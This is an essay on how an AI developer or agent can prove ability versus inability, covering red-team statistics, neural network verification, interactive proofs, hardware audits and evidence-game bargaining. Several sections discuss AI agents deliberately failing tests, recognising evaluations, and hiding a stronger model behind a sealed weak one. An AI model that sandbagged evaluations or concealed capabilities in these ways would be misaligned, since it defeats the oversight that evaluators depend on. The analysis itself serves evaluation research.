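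A claim that covers several abilities also needs a correction for multiple tests. If a developer tests ten abilities separately at 95% confidence, and the model succeeds at the threshold rate on all ten, the chance of wrongly concluding that it lacks at least one is about 40%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by ten. For a 1% threshold, the developer then needs 528 straight failures per ability instead of 299.

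Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a dangerous capability were too small, and so had too little statistical power, to support the accompanying policy claims. The models may well lack those capabilities.

The number of trials can also be misleading. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which covers tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, notes that test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then by a rough correction 520 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent ones. If no prompt provokes a harmful output, the upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs is then about 2%, up from 0.57%.

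Even a perfect calculation applies only to the kind of prompts A tested. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That isn't necessarily a fault, because attackers don't write like ordinary users either. But zero successes in one group of prompts put no limit on the success rate in another without some reason to think that the two groups produce similar results.

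### When a clean record outweighs one success

One success often seems more informative than any number of failures. Kaur works out when this is true by comparing the hypothesis that the model produces harmful outputs at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The same arithmetic applies to success at any task. Kaur measures evidence in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds between the two hypotheses.

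The figures below are for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used test set. The first column gives the higher of the two rates.

| Higher rate | Evidence from no successes | Evidence from exactly one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
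| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

The reversal follows from how many successes A should expect. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five successes, and at half that rate between two and three. Seeing none would be surprising at either rate, but much more so at 1%. At 0.01% or half that rate, a tester should expect no successes, so seeing none provides almost no evidence about which rate is right. A single success would be about twice as likely at the higher rate, so it would provide almost one bit of evidence.

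If the higher rate is p, a clean record over n prompts provides roughly np/2 of evidence for the lower rate, measured in natural logarithms, and a single success provides ln 2 − np/2 for the higher rate. These are equal when np = ln 2, or when p is about 0.13% for 520 prompts. The clean record is stronger evidence than the single success when p is above that value, and weaker when p is below it.

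Kaur uses this result to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them almost worthless, and at a 1% rate finds a clean record 1.4 times as strong as one observed harm. But at that rate, one harm in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate. A single harm favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%. The clean record therefore outweighs a harm that points the other way only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

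More testing soon becomes impractical for rare events. If A can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean record can't even halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%.

Both of Kaur's hypotheses so far allow some successes, but the result is very different if the question is whether the model can produce the output under any method. Suppose a procedure reports a false success once in 1,000 times when the model is incapable. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 1,000. Finding no successes on ordinary prompts hardly changes the odds, because a capable model might show the ability only very rarely on such prompts.

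A failure by better testers can be stronger evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team gets the harmful output from 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by this team provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team uses, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

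To know that the team succeeds 90% of the time, A has to test the team on models known to have the ability. Kaur notes that developers often build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a campaign failed because the model lacks the ability or because the testers didn't manage to bring it out.

### An agent can fail on purpose

Inability is harder to prove than ability for two reasons. A claim of inability covers a vast range of setups, usually without a proof that deals with them all at once. Also, an agent can perform below its ability but not above it. The asymmetry doesn't come from statistics, which tre

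 successes and failures alike once the setup is fixed.

Deliberate failure matters even if A has found the best possible setup. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has an ability. A's testers would find the ability in 90% of the models that have it and never report it in a model that doesn't. If B always does its best, one test campaign that finds nothing lowers A's estimate from 50% to 9%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 1%.

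Now suppose a capable B would decide beforehand, with probability one half, to fail every test. One failed campaign then lowers A's estimate only to 35%. Further failures can never bring it below one third, because they all depend on the same decision.

Kaur makes a similar point about models that recognise a test and adopt a single strategy for it. Running more tests can't reveal more about the model than that strategy allows. Using a reference model that always tries its best would also overstate how well the testers can assess a model that doesn't.

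Without outside help, an incapable B will succeed at a fresh task only by luck, however hard it tries. A can therefore interpret a success in much the same way whatever B was trying to do, but can learn about B's ability from a failure only if B was trying to succeed.

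## Ways to make an inability credible

Some evidence of inability doesn't depend on whether B is trying to succeed. B can offer a mathematical proof about its model, point to a physical limit on its machines, or give up something the ability requires.

### Checking every input

If there are few enough possible inputs, A can run the model on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running one model on all of them takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. This gives the model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 models. The same method would settle a claim of inability equally well. The model could not hide an ability by failing deliberately,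 because there would be no untested input on which it could do better.

Gross and colleagues found this feasible only for lists of up to four numbers. By their formula for the computation required, a list of ten numbers would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A graphics processor doing 10^14 operations a second would need more than 7,000 years to finish.

Knowing how the model works makes shorter proofs possible. These transformers attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this to analyse the model's parts separately, which cut the work by a factor of four million, to about 2^25 operations. But the accuracy they could guarantee fell to 95.3%, and a still shorter proof guaranteed only 70.2%. This loss matters for a claim of inability. If a "right" answer were one that didn't reveal a secret, a 95.3% guarantee would leave nearly 800,000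 inputs on which the model might reveal it.

If A can see only inputs and outputs, it has to test every input, because a model could behave differently on just the one it skipped. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) finds that in the worst case such a checker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole range. To do better, A or a program that A trusts has to use the weights.

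### Certificates for whole regions

A formal certificate proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how verification programs find those limits. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds y₁ and y₂.

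The simplest method computes limits one layer at a time. Since y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, it gives limits of −4 and 4 for their sum. A better method keeps track of the formulas, which add up to 2x₁, and so gives limits of −2 and 2. If B claims that the output never exceeds 3, the simplest method leaves the claim unsettled, while the better one proves it for infinitely many inputs at once. When the limits are still too loose, the program can split the region and treat each part separately, but the number of parts may grow exponentially.

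*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round of an annual competition in which these programs attempted proofs about networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest network was an image classifier, and the programs had to check only the effect of slightly altering a particular picture. The dedicated transformer benchmark used networks of about 70,000 parameters and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. One benchmark required proofs over an entire bounded range of inputs, but its networks, which help to control simple machines, had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

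Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, the verifier needed about 1.5 gigabytes for its intermediate values to check a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights. Transformers' attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, are another obstacle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that methods guaranteed to reach an answer scale poorly to these layers.

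The competition's rules also treat existence claims and universal claims differently. A program that reports that a property fails must supply a counterexample, which the organisers then run, but one that reports that the property holds doesn't have to supply a proof, although Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until programs supply proofs, A has to trust them, and three of the seven gave some wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A certificate therefore has to specify the arithmetic as well as the network.

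A certificate also has to describe the right property. *Spec2Weights* (2026) certifies small networks written by language models, and notes that a network built from an outdated tax schedule would pass as easily as one built from the current schedule. These networks can also fail without warning outside the certified range.

For full-sized language models, the guarantees are much narrower. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, but on one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of possible answers and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the finished answers that obey a rule have a total probability of 60%, those that break it have 15%, and the unfinished ones have 25%. The model's chance of breaking the rule is then between 15% and 40%, and finishing more answers narrows that range.

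This takes about two minutes per prompt for answers of at most 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the model has at least a 90% chance of obeying the rule, so a prompt certified as safe could still produce insecure code up to one time in ten. In a test for insecure code, the program certified only 19 to 59 of 300 prompts, depending on the model. They also point out that an earlier method gives only a minimum for the chance of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Their method and the one in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) both assess a fixed prompt, so neither covers the other prompts B might use.

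*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried to certify classifiers that flag harmful text. For classifiers based on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to certify whole regions turned up counterexamples. Weaker certificates, covering only part of a modelled distribution of harmful inputs, reached 90% and 80% at the best-performing threshold. A filter with that guarantee may be useful, but an opponent who can choose the input will look for the remaining 10% or 20%.

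### Proof by question and answer

If NP and co-NP are different, some true claims of the form "no input works" have no short written proof. But B may still be able to convince A by answering A's questions. Around 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised such a method for proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. Adi Shamir extended it to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length.

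Suppose a puzzle has the conditions "a or b", "not a" and "not b". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, B and A turn it into the formula

P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b).

Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it fails, so P is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment of true and false. Adding P over all four assignments therefore counts the solutions. B claims that the total is 0 and proves it as follows.

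1. B adds up the cases for b and sends A the result, g(a) = P(a, 0) + P(a, 1) = a − a². A checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0, as B claimed.
2. A picks a random number for a, say 5. Since g(5) = −20, B now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
3. B sends h(b) = P(5, b) = −4(5 − 4b)(1 − b). A checks that h(0) + h(1) = −20.
4. A picks a random number for b, say 3, and finds h(3) = −56. It then calculates P(5, 3) directly from the puzzle, gets −56 as well, and accepts.

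In this example, A could have checked the four assignments itself. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, but A needs only 100 rounds. If the puzzle had a solution, B would have to send a false formula in some round to get a total of 0. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so when A picks a random number, B almost certainly has another false claim to defend. This continues until A finds the error by doing its own calculation. In practice the parties keep only remainders after dividing by a large prime. With a prime near 2^61 and a puzzle of 400 conditions, B's chance of cheating successfully is less than one in ten trillion.

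A has little work to do, but B generally has to add up about 10^30 cases just to write down the first formula for a 100-variable puzzle. An agent that proves its weakness this way needs enormous computing power, or must hire someone who has it. No one using known general methods could do the work for a language model and every possible prompt.

Interactive proofs are more practical when B can do the checking but A can't, or when B doesn't want to show A the weights. B could run a verification program on its sealed model and give A a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly and found no counterexample.

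### Limits of size, computation and architecture

Some inabilities follow from counting. A device that can store 10 gigabytes can't reproduce 11 gigabytes of random data it saw earlier, because it has too few possible states to tell all the data sets apart. It would have to guess the missing gigabyte, with a chance of one in 2^(8 billion). No prompt or training method changes this. However, few abilities that matter in a conflict require so much storage.

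Limits on computing power are more relevant and harder to prove. Weis needed about 30 GPU-years to factor RSA-896, so a party with ten similar GPUs would need about three years by the same method. But nobody has proved that factoring must take that long, and a better algorithm would remove the limit even if the party acquired no new hardware.

There are also proved limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass. Its layers process all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel work but no consecutive steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and numbers of limited precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, each computing "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote.

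*Let Me Think!* (2025) uses this result as evidence that such a transformer can't always tell in one pass whether two points in a network are connected. The conclusion depends on a standard but unproved assumption, since nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). A firmer result applies if the numbers' precision stays fixed as the input grows. The transformer then loses the equivalent of majority gates, and mathematicians have proved that circuits without these gates can't decide, at every input length, whether most of the input's bits are 1.

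Making a model larger doesn't necessarily remove its limits. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that widening a transformer in step with any fixed power of the input's length leaves it within TC⁰. Adding layers helps much more. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can determine whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another.

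B can get around the limit more easily by letting the model write out intermediate steps. The results below come from Kolaitis and Sengupta and assume an input of n tokens, but they cover more than one type of attention.

| Intermediate tokens allowed | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a multiple of n | Only problems solvable in time proportional to n² |
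| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer program can solve |

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes a result in which one fixed transformer runs any program its prompt contains, writing a number of tokens proportional to the program's running time. A model with a tool that runs code can do the same with one call.

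Most of these limits also rule out only solutions that work for inputs of every length, so a transformer might still solve the connection problem for every network that fits in its prompt. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites lower bounds by Chen and colleagues that depend on a model's width, precision and number of attention heads, and that don't rely on unproved assumptions. These bounds are better suited to a particular model, but they still apply only to limited computation, so to rely on one, A would have to control how many tokens the model can write and which tools it can call.

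### Evidence about training

B can also show how it made the model. Suppose B removed all material about factoring from the training data. It could publish a cryptographic commitment to the data, the starting weights, the random numbers and copies of the weights saved during training. A would inspect the data, rerun some randomly chosen segments of the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that the results match, allowing for small rounding differences.

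Suppose the training has 10,000 segments and A reruns 299 of them, chosen at random, which takes about 3% of the original computation. If B falsified 100 segments, A would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If B falsified only one, A's chance would be 3%. A single segment may be enough to teach the model a skill it was already close to having, so random checks are much better for establishing roughly how a model was made than for ruling out a small secret addition.

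Even a perfect record of filtered training data doesn't prove an inability, though it is good evidence about what the model learned directly. A model that never saw a text about factoring may know enough arithmetic and programming to work out a method, or B may supply one in the prompt. The filter may also have missed relevant texts, particularly if B trained the model on the output of another model that had the skill.

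A record of the computing power used in training similarly lets A compare the model with others trained with the same amount and predict that it will be about as capable. This forecast is based on past models, so a more efficient training method could make it wrong.

### Giving the ability up

B can destroy or hand over what an ability requires instead of proving that it never had the ability. To show that it has erased a model from a device, B can let A disconnect the device, fill its entire memory with random data, and ask for all of it back. If the device still held a 10-gigabyte model, it would have no room for 10 gigabytes of the random data and would almost certainly fail the test.

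This works only if A knows how much memory the device has, since a hidden chip could hold the model. It also doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

If B surrenders its hardware, it can still keep a copy of the weights, but it loses the machines it needs to run many copies or train new models. A can see the machines leave. The loss lasts only until B buys or rents others, which may take an afternoon for a few GPUs and years for a large data centre.

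B can also place the model in outside custody. A third party might keep the only usable copy, or B might keep an encrypted copy while two custodians each hold half of the key. The custodians could let B use the model only for agreed purposes. This preserves some of the model's value, but A has to trust the custodians to resist pressure from B, and B has to trust them not to leak the model or give it to A.

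All of these measures mean giving up significant benefits, because most abilities have several uses. A model that can find weaknesses in A's software can probably find them in B's own, so giving up that ability also weakens B's defences.

### The second model

Because a proof covers only the sealed model, B could seal a weak one, prove that it can't do the task, erase it in front of witnesses, and use a stronger one the next day. Improving the proof wouldn't help, because every statement in it would already be true.

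This problem arises in a simple form when agents offer to show each other their code. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, opens a series of forum posts on conflict between advanced AIs. One reader asked how an agent given a copy of its counterpart to inspect would verify that the copy was genuine. Someone replied that the question was important and that research on agents who can read each other's code hardly discusses it. One of the authors explained that they had assumed advanced AIs might solve the problem in ways people can't anticipate, but conceded that such AIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

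Another participant suggested giving the counterpart direct access to the device the agent is communicating from. This could establish that the code being inspected is the code producing the messages. But the agent on that device might still be a modified copy of a more powerful agent. The same participant noted that the counterpart may have to keep track of every copy, including offline copies set to start later.

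A needs to know that the model it inspected is the one it is dealing with, and that B has nothing stronger. Sealed weights and supervised hardware can establish the first. The second is a claim about everything B owns, can rent or could borrow from an ally, so a single hidden machine running a stronger model would make it false.

Unlike a universal claim about prompts, this one is about physical things. Model files are small and easy to hide, but a large model needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Chips come from factories that keep sales records, and running many chips takes buildings, cooling and electricity. A could therefore try to account for all of B's hardware and check what each machine is running.

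The accounting has to be very complete. Suppose records show that B bought 10,000 GPUs, and A has inspected 9,900 of them. The missing 100 could repeat a 30-GPU-year calculation like the one behind RSA-896 in less than four months. Random inspections wouldn't help much, because B would keep the missing GPUs off the list A samples from.

A party can most easily make an inability credible when only large, visible resources would overcome it. If a task needs 100,000 GPUs working together and A finds no sign that B has such a facility, A can reasonably conclude that B cannot do the task. If the task runs on one GPU, B's claim that it cannot do the task remains in doubt even after an excellent inventory of its GPUs.

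A proof of ability does not have this gap. If B shows that one of its models can do a task, having a second model can only make B more capable.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

The nearest existing practice is the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Buhl and colleagues with introducing "inability arguments", in which a developer argues that a system is safe because it can't do something dangerous. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. The developer starts with a claim such as "the model cannot perform this attack", breaks it into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence, mainly from capability tests.

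Developers in aviation or nuclear power can often start from a precise specification of what each part does. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers instead discover a model's capabilities after training it, so they have to rely on tests. An argument that a model cannot do something can also go out of date when the model changes, and a company that uses another firm's model may not know when the supplier has updated it.

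Making a safety case is easier than convincing a rival in a negotiation that an AI developer lacks a capability. A developer that wants to release a model has to show that this model is safe in its intended use, and keeping a more capable model on its own servers doesn't undermine that argument. A rival, however, would mostly care whether the developer had such a model.

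## Bargaining when strength can be proved and weakness cannot

Suppose B can prove that it has an ability but has no way to make an inability credible. B is then like the agent in Ben-Porath and colleagues' piano example, who can prove that she can play the piano but not that she can't.

How much A learns in this position depends on what B wants A to believe. If B wants to seem strong, A can often work out exactly how strong B is, even when B is weak and has proved nothing. If B wants to seem weak, A's estimate of B's strength does not change.

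### What each type can prove

Ben-Porath and colleagues describe evidence by listing the statements that each type can prove. This list is the type's evidence set. They treat a statement as a set of types, namely those for which it is true. If T is the set of all types, then proving T amounts to proving nothing, because T rules nobody out, and anyone can do it by staying silent. The piano example has two evidence sets:

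E(player) = { {player}, T }

E(non-player) = { T }

Evidence must be true, so a type can prove only sets that include it. Evidence must also be consistent, which means that if one type can prove a set, every type in that set can prove it too. Banging on the keys therefore proves only T, because someone who can play can make the same noise.

This works only if the list of types is complete. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that a deed with my name on it proves only that I have either owned a house or obtained a forged document. Similarly, an AI agent B could present an answer it got from somewhere else, which is why a demonstration needs a sealed model and a supervised run.

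Strength usually comes in degrees, so we need more than two types. In the one-sided case, type t can prove "at least s" for every s up to t, and nothing else. If t̄ is the strongest type, the evidence set is:

E(t) = { [s, t̄] : s ≤ t }

Lipman calls this a "truthful lower bound". He attributes it to later work by Dziuda and to *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990), which studied players who can make certifiable statements before a game begins. The person with $20 in Lipman's example has this kind of evidence because she can show any amount up to $20.

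Similarly, an AI agent that factors a 250-digit number has not shown that this is its limit, because an agent that could manage 300 digits might have chosen to stop at 250. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, describes the same structure in a model of AI agents by Bergemann, Koh and Morris.

When evidence is one-sided, a single proof is enough, because proving "at least 250 digits" also proves every weaker claim B could make. With other kinds of evidence, one proof sometimes isn't enough. For example, a pianist who plays both classical music and blues, but has time for only one piece, can prove either skill but not both.

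### Unraveling from the top

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in a box and may state a minimum, such as "at least three", or say nothing, but may not lie. A buyer should take silence to mean that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so and got a better price. For the same reason, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

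The same reasoning applies to strength. Suppose B's chance of winning a conflict is 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70%, and A considers all five equally likely. Assume for now that the two don't fight and instead divide 100 units according to A's estimate, so B gets 50 units if A puts B's chance at 50%. B then wants A's estimate to be as high as possible.

If no type of B proves anything, A's estimate is 50. A B whose true figure is 60 can raise that estimate to at least 60 by proving that its figure is at least that high, and a B at 70 can raise it further. But if those two types offer proof, only the other three stay silent, and A's estimate of a silent B falls to 40. A B at 50 then also does better by proving its strength.

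| Types still silent | A's estimate after silence | Types that gain by proving their strength |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 60 and 70 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 30, 40 | 35 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | none |

A and B can both do the whole calculation in their heads before either says anything, so the table shows steps of reasoning rather than a series of events. A proper proof shows that no other outcome is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each type of B does the best it can given how A interprets evidence, and A's interpretation fits what the types actually do. The types are t₁ to t_N, from weakest to strongest.

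1. The strongest type can prove "at least t_N". No other type fits, so A's estimate must be t_N. In equilibrium the strongest type can't settle for less.
2. No weaker type sends the same message as t_N. If one did, A's estimate after that message would be an average, and so would be below t_N.
3. The next type can prove "at least t_(N−1)", so it gets an estimate of at least t_(N−1). It can't get more, because the only stronger type sends a different message.
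4. The same argument works for each type in turn, down to t₁. A estimates its strength correctly too, though t₁ can prove nothing about itself.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found a shorter proof, which also works for one-sided evidence. Every type can ensure that A doesn't underestimate its strength. But if A reasons correctly, its estimates are right on average, so in the example they average 50. If A overestimated one type, it would have to underestimate another, which that type could prevent. A's estimate is therefore exactly right for every type.

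Both proofs assume that A takes proof seriously. Milgrom noticed that without this assumption there is another stable outcome, in which a buyer ignores everything a salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing course alone. He set it aside as unnatural because the buyer would have to ignore precise and relevant information even if the salesman provided it.

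### Skeptical beliefs

We still have to show that full revelation is itself an equilibrium. Suppose A holds a skeptical belief, meaning that A always assumes B is the weakest type that fits what B has proved. If B proves "at least 50", A accepts the proof and assumes that B is at exactly 50.

B gains nothing by being vague with such a reader, and does best to prove the highest lower limit it truthfully can. If B's strength is 50, it proves "at least 50", and A correctly assumes that B is no stronger than that. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that A holds skeptical beliefs in every equilibrium in this setting, so A isn't just being cautious. If A were more generous towards some message, the weakest type that could send it would get more than its true strength, which the proof has ruled out.

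Grossman stressed that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, because they infer it from what the seller knows and wants. That matters for AI agents, which may meet only once and have no record of earlier conflicts to consult. But the reasoning requires A to know what B could have proved and to follow the argument through, which real readers may not do.

### Why "at least" is enough

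Grossman and Milgrom let the seller make any true statement, including one that gives the exact quality. One-sided evidence allows far fewer statements, but the result is the same because the missing statements are all upper limits, which are of no use to a B that wants to seem strong. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that a sender with complete evidence could rule out the types above her own, but doing so wouldn't affect her payoff.

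They also show that when B wants the highest possible estimate, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if and only if every type can prove some statement for which it is the weakest type that fits. One-sided evidence meets this condition because t is the weakest type that fits "at least t", and the weakest type of all can stay silent.

The condition fails if the only available test is one that types 60 and 70 pass and the others fail. A would then estimate B's strength at 65 after a pass and 40 after silence. If B is type 50, it would get less than its true strength because it cannot prove that it is stronger than the two types below it.

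A can still infer an upper limit on B's strength, but from B's motives rather than from evidence. If B proves only "at least 50", A can conclude that B is no stronger than 50, because a stronger B would have proved more. In Milgrom's example, a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

### Back to the 100 units

In the earlier game, A could offer B either 70 or 30. At q = 0.5 it offered 30, which a strong B refused. In this version, a strong B can prove its strength with no deduction from its payoff.

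A weak B has to stay silent, so after silence A can't think it more than 50% likely that B is strong. A would need to be 80% sure of that before offering 70, so it offers 30. A strong B could refuse 30 and fight for an expected 60, but it proves its strength instead because that gets it 70. Only a weak B stays silent, and it accepts 30.

| | No proof possible | Strong B can prove its strength |
|---|---|---|
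| Strong B gets | 60, by fighting | 70 |
| Weak B gets | 30 | 30 |
| A expects | 45 | 50 |
| Chance of conflict | 50% | 0% |

Proof recovers the 10 units that A's ignorance used to cost the two sides on average, and A and B gain 5 each.

A can now tell when B is weak without any proof of weakness, because a strong B would have proved its strength. A weak B doesn't have to go through thousands of trials, produce a certificate for its network or let anyone count its GPUs. The difficulty of proving an inability therefore does no harm in this kind of bargaining.

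A doesn't need a binding promise to offer only 30 when B says nothing either, since 30 is A's best offer in that case. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) prove a more general result for agents that always want a higher reward. Under natural conditions on the evidence, a principal who sees the evidence and then chooses the reward gets the same outcome as one who commits to a reward policy beforehand.

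The result depends on the odds. If q were above 0.8, A would be willing to offer 70 to a silent B, and a strong B would not need to prove anything.

Being recognised doesn't hurt the weak B in this game, because it would have got 30 anyway, but in other games revealing weakness can do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and none, and an AI system knows whether the defender is strong and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI has an incentive to prove it, because the attacker then does best not to attack. The AI therefore can't credibly stay silent about a strong defender, so its silence reveals that the defender is weak. As a result, the defender does worse on average than if the AI didn't exist. The AI could avoid this by committing to silence before it learns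 how strong the defender is.

### When B wants to seem weak

Now suppose the preference is reversed. A is deciding whether to restrict B's access to computing power, and B wants to avoid restrictions whether it is strong or weak. Restricting B lowers A's payoff by 20 units. Leaving B unrestricted lowers it by 50 units on average if B is strong and by nothing if B is weak. A therefore does best to restrict B when 50q is more than 20, which means when q is above 0.4.

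At q = 0.5, A would like to know B's type, and a weak B would like to reveal it. But a weak B can only stay silent or say that it is weak, and a strong B can do the same. The strong B could prove its strength, but doing so would bring on the restrictions. So both types keep quiet, and A still thinks there is a 50% chance that B is strong.

A therefore restricts B and loses 20. If it could tell the types apart, it would restrict B only half the time and lose 10 on average. A weak B is restricted, which benefits nobody. At q = 0.3, A makes the opposite mistake. It leaves B unrestricted even when B is strong, for an expected loss of 15. In each case A acts on its prior, the probability it started with.

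Adding more types doesn't help. If the five types from 30 to 70 in the earlier example now all want A's estimate to be as low as possible, proving "at least 60" cannot bring a lower estimate than silence. If it did, the types at 60 and 70 would both offer that proof, and the three weaker types, which can't, would stay silent. A would then estimate 65 after the proof and 40 after silence, which contradicts the assumption that the proof brings the lower estimate. The same contradiction follows for any other lower limit that B might prove. In equilibrium, A's estimate is the 50 it began with, whatever the types say.

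*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) describes the difference in general terms for senders whose preferences don't depend on their type. In every equilibrium, the types fall into groups ranked by payoff. Each group has evidence that no type in a lower-payoff group can produce.

If B wants to seem strong, the strongest type sets itself apart first, then the next strongest, until every type can be told apart. If B wants to seem weak, the weak types would gain most from forming their own group, but stronger types could join it because they can prove everything a weak type can. All types therefore stay in one group.

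Skeptical beliefs don't help A here. The least favourable type that fits silence is now the strongest, so a skeptical A would treat every silent B as strong. Skepticism pushes a B that wants to seem strong to prove more, but a weak B under the same pressure has nothing more to offer. The skeptical belief would be wrong whenever B was weak, and at q = 0.3 it would lead A to spend 20 to avoid an expected loss of 15.

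This would change if B could prove an upper limit on its strength, which is why certificates and hardware inventories matter most when B wants to seem weak. If each type could prove "at most t", unraveling would start with the weakest type instead of the strongest, and A would infer from silence that B was the strongest type. Even a crude limit helps. Suppose an inspection of B's hardware can establish only that its chance of winning is at most 40%. The types at 30 and 40 would ask for the inspection, and A would estimate their chance at 35%, while its estimate for the rest would rise from 50% to 60%.

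### Both cases in one picture

In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) draw each type as a point, with an arrow from one type to another if the first would gain by passing for the second. They call this the masquerade relation.

Suppose B makes a statement that several types could have made. A looks among them for a worst-case type, one that no other type in the group has an arrow to. A can safely attribute the statement to that type, because none of the others would gain by passing for it. This rule defines skepticism without ranking types as "high" or "low".

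Hagenbach and colleagues prove that full revelation, where A learns every type, is possible only if each type has its own statement for which it is a worst-case type. They call such a collection of statements an evidence base. If there is an evidence base and the arrows never form a loop, an equilibrium with full revelation exists.

With two types and one-sided evidence, the picture looks like this:

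| | B wants to seem strong | B wants to seem weak |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | weak → strong | strong → weak |
| Worst-case type after silence | weak | strong |
| Worst-case type after proof of strength | strong | strong |
| Statement that identifies a strong B | proof of strength | proof of strength or silence |
| Statement that identifies a weak B | silence | none |

The two columns have the same evidence and differ only in the direction of the arrows. With five types, "at least 50" fits 50, 60 and 70. If the arrows point upwards, the worst-case type is 50, which is the type that needs this statement. If they point downwards, the worst-case type is 70. The same is true of every statement that anyone can prove, so none of the other four types has a statement for which it is the worst case. This rules out full revelation. The stronger conclusion, that A's estimate doesn't move at all, requires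 the argument about groups.

Suppose B wants to seem strong enough to get good terms, but not so strong that it alarms A. It would most like to pass for 60, then 70, 50, 40 and 30, in that order. Most of the arrows still point upwards, and each of the three weaker types can still make a statement that no type wanting to pass for it could make. But there is now an arrow from 70 down to 60, and because a B at 60 can't prove that it isn't at 70, that one arrow is enough to prevent full revelation.

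## Why a strong agent may decline to prove its strength

A can conclude from B's silence that B is weak only if A knows that a strong B would have offered proof. A strong B may stay silent because the proof would take more resources than it would bring in, or because it has no proof to give. A demonstration may also expose a weak point, or show A how to copy or counter the ability.

### When the proof costs too much

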